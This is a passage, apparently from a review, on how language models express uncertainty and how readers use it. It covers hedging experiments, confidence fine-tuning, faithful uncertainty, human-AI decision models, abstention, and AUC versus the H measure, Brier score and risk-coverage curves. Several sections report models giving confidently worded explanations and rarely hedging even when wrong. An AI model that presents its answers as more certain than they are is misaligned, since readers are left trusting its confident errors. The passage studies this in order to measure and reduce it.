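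The phrases alone could therefore explain nearly all of the participants' success with GPT-3.5. Someone could score this well without reading the questions, by giving 30 to every "not sure", 60 to every "somewhat sure" and 90 to every "sure". That person would be repeating the model's confidence without checking its answers, which fits the study's finding that matched wording did not change the accuracy of people's own answers.

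Readers who rely on the model's stated confidence will also trust its confident errors. The model that named Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award was 93% confident, so the rule would have it write "I am sure", and a reader who relied on that phrase would trust the wrong answer more. Researchers could test whether people add anything by computing the human AUC separately for answers that came with the same phrase. The phrase can't help readers tell those answers apart, so any AUC above 0.5 would have to come from the reader's knowledge or the rest of the text.

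### Hedges tested directly

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed people hedges without filtering the ratings afterwards. In their two-partner puzzle, a human "Helper" sees a target pattern and describes the pieces it needs, while an AI "Worker", GPT-4.1, chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces that the Helper can't see. In the puzzles used for the study, the Worker picked the right piece 36% of the time. Taking the Helper's point of view, 210 people watched recordings, rated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen correctly, and said whether they would accept the move.

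Each person saw one of five versions. The first had the Worker's original message, which was often vague or merely repeated the Helper's words. Others added a precise description of the chosen piece, with or without expressions of uncertainty. In one of the hedged versions, the researchers used their knowledge of the right piece to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, a hedge appeared whenever the model's own uncertainty was above a fixed level. The last version kept the original message but revealed the Worker's board. The table adds the one-point area for each:

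| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | One-point area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.50 |
| Message and description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Message, description and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.69 |
| Message, description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.55 |
| Original message and visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.67 |

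With the original message, the AUC of people's ratings was also 0.50. Adding a description of about five words helped considerably, whereas dozens of extra words had made no difference in Experiment 2. People could check the puzzle description because they knew which piece the Helper wanted. Most of the people who read GPT-3.5's long explanations lacked the knowledge to check them.

Hedges placed on the wrong moves worked about as well as seeing the board, but no real system could place them this way, because it would need to know which moves were wrong. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty seemed to do harm. People who saw them were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw only the description, although the difference was not statistically significant. People accepted 49% of the right moves that were hedged by mistake, compared with 87% of the same moves without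 the hedge.

In the human study, the model's confidence gave readers almost no information about which moves were wrong. To measure the model's uncertainty, Poelitz and colleagues asked it to divide its belief among all the pieces, and they added a hedge when the belief was widely spread. The belief in the chosen piece had an AUC of 0.65 over all the recorded moves, but only 0.50, or chance, on the moves in the human study. Of the moves that received a hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves. The readers' confidence was also at chance, so there was no discrimination gap to close.

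This study and the one by Steyvers and colleagues therefore agree more than they seem to. Hedges help if the confidence behind them separates right answers from wrong ones, as GPT-3.5's confidence did, but hedges placed without regard to correctness only make people more doubtful about everything. According to Poelitz and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues found that replies beginning with phrases like "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence and their agreement with the model but did not make people more accurate.

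People also need to understand what a signal of uncertainty means. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, none of the uncertainty displays significantly improved accuracy. Some participants used the shading on individual words as an "attention guide" to what to check, but others complained that they couldn't tell how the system had calculated its certainty, which made it hard to act on.

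### Why default explanations sound sure

Models rarely hedge unprompted, which is puzzling if they can write hedges and have a useful signal to base them on. Steyvers and colleagues suggested two causes, and other work is relevant to both. The first is training on human preferences, and the second is that models justify an answer after committing to it.

Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues that training on human preferences penalizes expressions of uncertainty. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which models had well-calibrated uncertainty after their initial training on text but became overconfident during later training. This only partly supports the first hypothesis. Much of the evidence concerns the models' probabilities, and GPT-3.5's probabilities still had an AUC of 0.75 when readers could learn very little from its explanations. Damage to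 the signal can't explain why the surviving signal didn't reach the text. Yona and colleagues also point out that models rarely express doubt even before the later training, because they have learned from text written in an authoritative tone. Preference training may have strengthened this existing tendency.

The best evidence for the second hypothesis comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Consistent with this, Kumaran found that verbal ratings are better at predicting whether a model will stand by an answer than whether the answer is right. However, both results are about ratings rather than explanations.

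Experiment 2 counts against a strong version of this hypothesis. Its prompts also gave the models an answer and described it as their own, yet the models wrote explanations that expressed doubt when told to. Being committed to an answer therefore doesn't force a model to explain it assertively. A simpler account is that the models wrote what the prompt requested, and because the default prompt asked only for an explanation, they made a case for the answer.

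Comparing text written before the answer with text written after it would test the commitment hypothesis more directly. The false-trust experiment came close, since it showed some people the reasoning that led to the answer and others an argument written afterwards, but its groups were too small to distinguish the effects of the two texts. To test the effect of preference training, researchers could have a model explain the same answers before and after that stage and ask people to rate both sets of explanations. Neither test appears to have been done.

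Newer models still rarely express doubt unprompted. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions to three OpenAI models, each produced a general hedge on fewer than 1% of turns. When the pieces were shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5's questions were somewhat well targeted. It asked on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had gone wrong and on 11% of the turns where the Worker had been right.

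### Training models to state their confidence

The selection rule needs token probabilities and a second prompt for every answer. Training a model to give a good confidence score with its answer would avoid both. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (trained them further on new examples) to do this.

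They built the training examples from the model's own answers. For each question, they drew ten answers, took the most common one, and counted how many of the ten matched it. They then replaced this count with the accuracy of answers that had the same count. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, eight matching answers out of ten might mean that the answer is right only 35% of the time, so 0.35 becomes the target. Finally, they added a little random noise and trained the model to write the common answer with the target as its confidence score. The trained model needs only one reply to give both an answer and a confidence score.

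The results for GPT-4.1-mini, trained on three datasets together, were:

| Test questions | AUC before | AUC after | AUC after training on both confidence tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.67 | |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), new | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine), new | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
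| LegalBench (law), new | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training on GSM8K alone gave almost the same result there, an increase from 0.53 to 0.76, while the ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The model's accuracy barely changed, so better answers don't explain the better discrimination. However, the researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, so the test sets for the first three datasets contained a larger share of doubtful cases than the originals.

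Gains were smaller, about 0.05 on average, on the three kinds of question that the model had not trained on. In a second task, the model had to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on confidence scores alone didn't improve these choices, or vice versa. Training on both together raised the AUC of the scores by a further 0.03 on new subjects, as the last column shows. It gave Llama a similar gain in AUC but made it worse at choosing between questions.

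In the study, training a model to write good confidence numbers did not help it compare two questions, so there is little reason to assume that the same training would make its explanations sound less sure when it is likely to be wrong. The study measured only the models' output and included no readers.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say whether they knew an answer. They asked the factual question and the question about knowledge in separate conversations, so that the model couldn't endorse an answer it had just written. Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the copies that scored best. A copy that says it knows the answer earns two points if it answers correctly and none if it doesn't, while a copy that says it doesn't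 know earns one point either way. A model can't gain by deliberately answering wrongly and claiming ignorance, because the correct answer would earn at least as much.

They measured discrimination on trivia with a version of d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of correct answers with a "yes") − Φ⁻¹(share of incorrect answers with a "yes")

A small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, went from 0.20 to 0.93, or from an AUC of about 0.56 to 0.74 on the bell-curve assumption. Its accuracy stayed near 42%, so it hadn't simply become better at trivia. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68. Gemini said "yes" to 96% of the questions. It was nearly always right to do so, because it answered 93% of them correctly, but saying "yes" so often gives a reader little help in finding the errors. Park and colleagues didn't test whether people could use any of these replies.

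### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should instead be faithful, meaning that it matches the model's own confidence, whether or not that confidence matches the facts. The model should say "I am confident" if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and "I am uncertain" if it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that this is achievable in principle because everything needed to check it is inside the model, whereas no model can be certain which of its beliefs are true.

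Faithful wording would convey the model's confidence without loss, but it couldn't raise the AUC above that of the confidence itself. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time would still come with "I am confident". Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. They also warn that a model could learn to imitate the style without its hedges depending on its confidence in the particular answer, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure.

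Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models towards this goal. The model writes several replies to a question, with a confidence score after each sentence. The researchers estimate its actual confidence in each sentence from how consistent its answers are, and count the share of sentences whose stated score is close to this estimate. Training reinforces replies with a higher share than the others. The model also has to predict its own share, and the closer the prediction, the stronger the reinforcement. With F as the actual share and F̂ as the predicted one, the multiplier for a reply that is more faithful than average is

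1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

If four of five sentences have faithful scores and the model predicts 60%, Z is 1 − (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.96, so the reply counts almost double. In a second step, another language model rewrites the text to express the scores as hedges.

Averaged over ten datasets, faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. Rewriting the confidence scores as words left faithfulness almost unchanged, at 0.82 and 0.83. With the same training but no self-prediction, the models reached 0.77 and 0.51. Prompts designed to bring out faithful hedges raised the original models only to 0.67 and 0.63. With the same kind of prompt, the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.70 and GPT-5 reached 0.61.

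More faithful wording isn't always a better guide to whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where lower is better. Adding self-prediction to the training made Llama's wording more faithful but worsened its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26, while for Qwen it improved both.

Participants in this study judged only style. They preferred the new hedges to those from an earlier fine-tuning method in 95% to 98% of comparisons, for their variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. They did not rate how likely the answers were to be right, so the study provides no human AUC. Variety could make discrimination harder, because readers of more natural prose have to decide whether "I believe" is stronger or weaker than "most likely", while participants in Experiment 2 had to rank only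 three fixed phrases. The rating task from Experiment 1 could show whether such readers would do better than 0.69.

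## What a given AUC is worth when someone must decide

When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, participants became better at telling which of the model's answers to doubt, with their AUC rising from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate.

The researchers attribute this to participants knowing too little to improve on the answers they doubted. A mathematical model by Li and Steyvers supports this explanation and shows who would benefit from a better signal and by how much.

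### Following the AI or relying on oneself

In the model, a person and an AI have each answered the same question, and the person sees how confident the AI is. The person follows the AI if its answer is more likely to be right than their own. This creates a switch point: above a certain level of AI confidence the person accepts the AI's answer, and below it they keep their own. If h is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's, the accuracy of the final answers is

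Combined accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit(h) − logit(a)) / d − d / 2

Logit means the log-odds. As before, d is the distance between the AI's confidence in right and wrong answers, with AUC = Φ(d / √2). Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do.

Suppose the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%. For 100 questions, the formula gives:

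| | AUC 0.59 | AUC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers that the person accepts | 65.6 | 57.8 |
| AI's right answers that the person sets aside | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| AI's wrong answers that the person sets aside | 3.4 | 15.2 |
| Questions set aside that the person gets right | 4.7 | 16.4 |
| **Total right** | **70.3** | **74.2** |

At an AUC of 0.59, the AI's confidence is such a weak guide that the person should overrule the AI on only about 8 questions, and gains almost nothing over always following it. At 0.75, the person should overrule it on about 27 questions and gains four correct answers.

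The size of the gain depends on what the person knows. With the AI's accuracy still at 70%, the formula gives:

| Person's own accuracy | Combined accuracy, AUC 0.59 | Combined accuracy, AUC 0.75 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 0.1 |
| 40% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 70.3% | 74.2% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 72.7% | 77.7% | 5.0 |
| 80% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 2.8 |

Knowing when the AI is unsure helps a person most when the two are about equally accurate. Someone guessing among four options gains almost nothing from it, because even the AI's doubtful answers are usually better than a guess. Li and Steyvers describe this as a boundary condition in which a person at chance should always defer to the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

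The participants in the original study were close to this boundary. The same formula applies to a reader's impression of an answer if that impression doesn't come from the knowledge behind the reader's own answer. If the participants would have got 35% right by themselves, like the online workers in the earlier study, and GPT-3.5 got 55%, raising their AUC from 0.589 to 0.694 would raise the best achievable accuracy from 55% to 56%. The matched ratings came from 60 people with about 13 questions each, far too few to detect a gain of one percentage point, so the unchanged accuracy is what the model predicts.

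These figures assume that the person makes ideal use of the AI's confidence, which means knowing how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, knowing their own accuracy, and always picking the likelier answer. The formula also assumes that every mistake is equally bad and that the log-odds of the AI's confidence follow two bell curves of equal width. In the simple version, the person has the same chance of being right on every question. Li and Steyvers also derive a version in which the person's confidence varies, and it shows the same pattern.

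In the simple version, the person is also as accurate on questions the AI finds hard as on the rest. This is often unrealistic, because both are likely to get an obscure question wrong. If the person's accuracy falls where the AI's confidence is low, the gain from overruling the AI is smaller than in the tables.

### An experiment with coloured dots

Li and Steyvers tested the model on a task in which people had some ability of their own. They recruited 110 people to watch three-second animations of falling dots and judge which of four colours was most common. That colour appeared 150 times and the others 100 times each. Participants chose a colour and rated their confidence, then saw an AI assistant's choice with its confidence from 0 to 100, and could revise their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials.

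Each person worked with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and AUC the researchers had set in advance. The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from each group's accuracy before advice:

| AI accuracy | AI AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
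| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four assistants with the same accuracy, a higher AUC led to more accurate final answers. It also made people more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement. The results are within four points of what the formula predicts, so people came fairly close to using the signal as well as they could.

The fifth assistant was right on only 55% of trials, but people who used it did better than people who used the more accurate assistants with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. They could tell almost perfectly from its confidence when to ignore it. Under the formula, the same reversal can also occur at more ordinary values. A person who is right 60% of the time would reach a combined accuracy of 71% with an AI that is right 65% of the time and has an AUC of 0.75, but 70% with an AI that is right 70% of the time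 and has an AUC of 0.59.

Most of the improvement in the experiment came at AUCs higher than language models usually reach on factual questions. As AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.76, final accuracy rose by only two points, which could be chance with 21 to 23 people per group. Participants also got feedback after every trial, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant. Chatbot users rarely find out so quickly whether each answer was right.

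### Leaving questions unanswered

People who can't improve on a doubtful answer may still benefit from knowing it is doubtful, because they can look up the answer, ask someone else or do without one. Li and Steyvers suggest, for example, consulting a small, cheap model first and passing the question to a larger one when the small one is unsure. A model can also withhold its least confident answers (abstention).

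A model that abstains when its confidence is low also withholds some right answers. Yona and colleagues estimated how many by simulating 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions with an AUC of 0.71, and adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. They then raised the threshold for answering until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions, which discarded 52% of the right answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at AUCs of about 0.95 or higher.

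A bell-curve calculation gives similar results and extends them to other values:

| AUC | Right answers lost | Wrong answers among those still given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.59 | 70% | 18% |
| 0.71 | 52% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 46% | 11% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 7% |

Filtering answers with an AUC of 0.50 is the same as discarding them at random. Filtering by how a typical reader judges default explanations would be only a little better, while filtering by GPT-3.5's own confidence would keep about a third of the correct answers that the reader would discard. This is a more tangible measure of the discrimination gap than the 0.16 difference in AUC, although both filters would discard many correct answers.

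The last column matters because the 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model leaves unanswered. In the simulation at an AUC of 0.71, the model gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about one in eight of the answers a user sees is wrong. With the same score distributions, limiting wrong answers to 5% of those given would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions at the highest scores, where a few confident errors can sharply raise the share of given answers that are wrong.

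Real models face the same trade-off. Yona and colleagues plot the results of leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the models rarely refuse to answer and make many errors, while the more cautious ones also withhold many right answers. None has both few errors and few refusals.

### Thresholds, costs and the share of wrong answers

The AUC averages over all thresholds, but a person who has to act uses one. The best threshold depends on the costs. If believing a wrong answer costs C₋ and rejecting a right one costs C₊, it pays to accept an answer when the probability p that it is right satisfies

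p > C₋ / (C₋ + C₊)

In a pub quiz, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one may be equally bad, so the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.5. If a wrong drug dose would do nine times as much harm as the delay from double-checking a right one, the threshold is 0.9. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, which a good AUC doesn't guarantee. If a reader's ratings are uniformly 22 percentage points too high, an answer rated 0.90 has only a 68% chance of being right, and in the drug example the reader should reject it.

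The same AUC also gives good protection against wrong answers when the model is accurate, but very little when most of its answers are wrong. On the bell-curve assumption, someone with an AUC of 0.75 could choose a threshold that accepts 54% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If one in ten of the model's answers is wrong, about 4% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If half are wrong, the share is 27%, and if nine in ten are wrong, it is 77%.

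Two judges can have the same AUC and be useful for different purposes. Suppose Ada and Ben each assess 100 answers, half of them right. Ada recognises 20 of the right answers with certainty, Ben recognises 20 of the wrong ones with certainty, and neither can tell their other 80 apart. Each ranks 1,000 of the 2,500 pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so both have an AUC of 0.70. But their ROC curves cross. Ada's climbs straight up the left-hand side and then runs in a straight line to the top right corner, while Ben's rises more gently from the start and reaches the top earlier.

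The table shows the lowest total cost each of them can achieve by choosing the best threshold, counting the cheaper mistake as 1:

| Costs | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a wrong answer costs 10, losing a right one costs 1 | 30 | 50 |
| Both cost 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Believing a wrong answer costs 1, losing a right one costs 10 | 50 | 30 |

When accepting a wrong answer is much worse than losing a right one, Ada can accept the 20 answers she is certain are right, though she loses the other 30 right ones. Ben's best option is to reject everything, because 30 wrong answers are among the 80 he can't separate. When losing a right answer is much worse, Ben can reject the 20 answers he is certain are wrong and accept the rest, while Ada's best option is to accept everything.

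According to *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019), the ROC curves of machine learning classifiers quite commonly dip below the diagonal near one end. If the dip is at the left-hand end, the answers with the highest confidence are wrong more often than answers picked at random, even if the AUC looks respectable. Someone who accepts only the most confident answers relies on that part of the curve.

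### Hand's objection

Statisticians have long known that the AUC can mislead when ROC curves cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that it has a much more serious fault, which is that when it is used to summarize how much harm a classifier's mistakes do, it weights those mistakes differently for each classifier.

The argument starts from the threshold rule above. Let c be C₋ / (C₋ + C₊), the share of the combined cost that comes from believing a wrong answer. For a calibrated judge, c is also the best threshold. The user's average loss per answer then depends on which values of c come up. If they are spread exactly as the judge's own confidences are, the average loss is

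L = 2 × π₊ × π₋ × (1 − AUC)

where π₊ and π₋ are the shares of right and wrong answers. A higher AUC therefore does mean a lower loss, but only for a mixture of decisions that the judge's own scores determine. A judge whose confidences are mostly near 0.9 is evaluated mainly on decisions in which a false belief costs nine times as much as a lost right answer. A judge whose confidences are mostly near 0.5 is evaluated mainly on decisions with equal costs. Yet the costs of believing a wrong drug dose depend on the patient and the drug, and they stay the same whoever assesses the answer.

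The objection applies to the discrimination gap. Once calibrated, ratings with an AUC of 0.59 would mostly lie within about ten points of the overall accuracy, because they separate right from wrong answers only weakly. GPT-3.5's confidence was spread from 0.25 to 1. If the two AUCs are read as measures of loss, they average over different decisions, so their difference is hard to interpret.

Hand's remedy, the H measure, evaluates every classifier with the same distribution over how serious one kind of mistake is relative to the other. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) recommends Beta(π₁ + 1, π₀ + 1) as the default, where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes. This distribution gives the most weight to cases in which mistakes about the rarer class are proportionally more serious. If one answer in ten is wrong, the most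 heavily weighted case is the one in which believing a wrong answer is nine times as serious as rejecting a right one.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the AUC can be linked to loss without letting the classifier determine the costs. If all values of c are equally likely, and the user takes the confidence of a randomly chosen answer as the threshold whatever the costs, the average loss again falls in a straight line as the AUC rises. The distribution of costs is now the same for every judge. For users who choose the best threshold, Flach and his colleagues recommend the area under the cost curve, which plots the loss against the costs, as a simpler alternative to the H measure.

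*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that other defenders of the AUC consider the cost distribution Hand chose for the H measure an unnatural guess. The paper adds that the H measure loses the clear diagonal that represents chance on a ROC plot. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) answer that the H measure allows for the context of use without requiring anyone to fix an exact cost ratio.

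Flach and colleagues disagree with Hand about which user to imagine, not really about his algebra. Their user ignores how serious each kind of error is when setting the threshold, which does happen, for instance when an editor has time to check only a certain number of answers. A doctor checking drug doses should set the threshold by how serious the errors are, so Hand's objection fully applies there. For either user, the AUC is still the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, which doesn't depend on how serious the errors are. That is enough to show that GPT-3.5's confidence contained more information about its mistakes than readers' ratings did, but not how much better off readers would have been with it.

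### Other measures

If the user's situation is known, a more specific measure may be better than any average over all possible penalties for errors. The partial AUC covers only the part of the ROC curve the user would accept. Someone willing to believe at most a fifth of the wrong answers can take the area under the curve over the first fifth of the horizontal axis, divided by its maximum. This is 0.46 for Ada, 0.17 for Ben and 0.10 for a guesser, a difference the full AUC does not show. However, someone has to choose the region, and when curves cross, a small change to its boundary can reverse the ranking.

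A risk-coverage curve plots the share of answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). Ada can answer 20% of the questions with no errors, while 37.5% of Ben's answers would be wrong at that coverage. At 80% coverage, 47% of Ada's answers and 37.5% of Ben's would be wrong. Yona and colleagues recommend a similar plot, the utility-error curve, which shows right answers against wrong answers, both as shares of all questions. It is the ROC curve with its axes rescaled by the shares of right and wrong answers, so it includes the base rate, which the AUC leaves out. They argue that both ECE and the AUC obscure how many right answers are lost to reach a given error rate, and that a new method should be shown to give more right answers at the same error rate.

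The Brier score, an average squared error, measures the quality of probabilities that people use without adjustment. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) connect it with the AUC through the way users choose thresholds. If a user takes the confidences at face value, sets the threshold at c and faces all values of c equally often, the average loss is proportional to the Brier score. Poor calibration therefore worsens a judge's Brier score even when the ranking is perfect. If nine in ten answers are right, the judge who gives 52% to every right answer and 51% to every wrong one has an AUC of 1 but a Brier score of 0.23. Giving 90% to every answer has an AUC of 0.5 and a much better Brier score of 0.09. The Brier score can mislead too, because the perfect ranking is far more useful if someone can recalibrate the scores first.

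Information measures express how much a confidence score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* uses one called answer-level meta-information:

Meta-information = (H(Z) − H(Z | B)) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of correctness, which is greatest when half the answers are right, and H(Z | B) is the entropy that remains once the confidence bin is known. The result is 0 if the bins give no information about correctness and 1 if they determine it completely. Ada and Ben both remove 24% of the uncertainty when half the answers are right. If 90% are right, and Ada still recognises two fifths of the right answers and Ben two fifths of the wrong ones, Ada removes 15% and Ben 31%, because spotting errors is more informative when errors are rare.

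Confidence scores with the same AUC can carry quite different amounts of information. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.75 on trivia and removed 5% of the uncertainty. After training, it had the same AUC on medical questions and removed 13%. Part of the difference may come from grouping the confidence scores into bins 0.1 wide to measure information. The untrained model's scores clustered at values such as 0.90 and 0.95, which fall in the same bin, so the AUC counts distinctions that the information measure discards. According to the paper, dividing by H(Z) also doesn't make the measure fully independent of accuracy.

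| Measure | Question it answers | What it needs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | How often does a right answer rank above a wrong one? | Leaves out costs, the share of wrong answers and calibration |
| Partial AUC | How good is the ranking in the range a user would accept? | Someone must choose the range |
| H measure | How low is the loss with the best thresholds, averaged over a fixed spread of costs? | Someone must choose the spread |
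| Risk-coverage curve | How many answers will be wrong if the user keeps a given share? | Depends on the share of wrong answers; gives no single number |
| Brier score | How good are the probabilities if people take them at face value? | Mixes discrimination with calibration |
| Meta-information | How much uncertainty about correctness does the score remove? | Depends on the bins and partly on accuracy |

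The risk-coverage curve is the most practical of these for a reader who must decide which of a chatbot's answers to check. Someone could use the public ratings from Steyvers and colleagues to draw one curve for the participants and another for the model on the same answers. The distance between the curves would show how many errors a reader could avoid by using the model's confidence at each level of caution.
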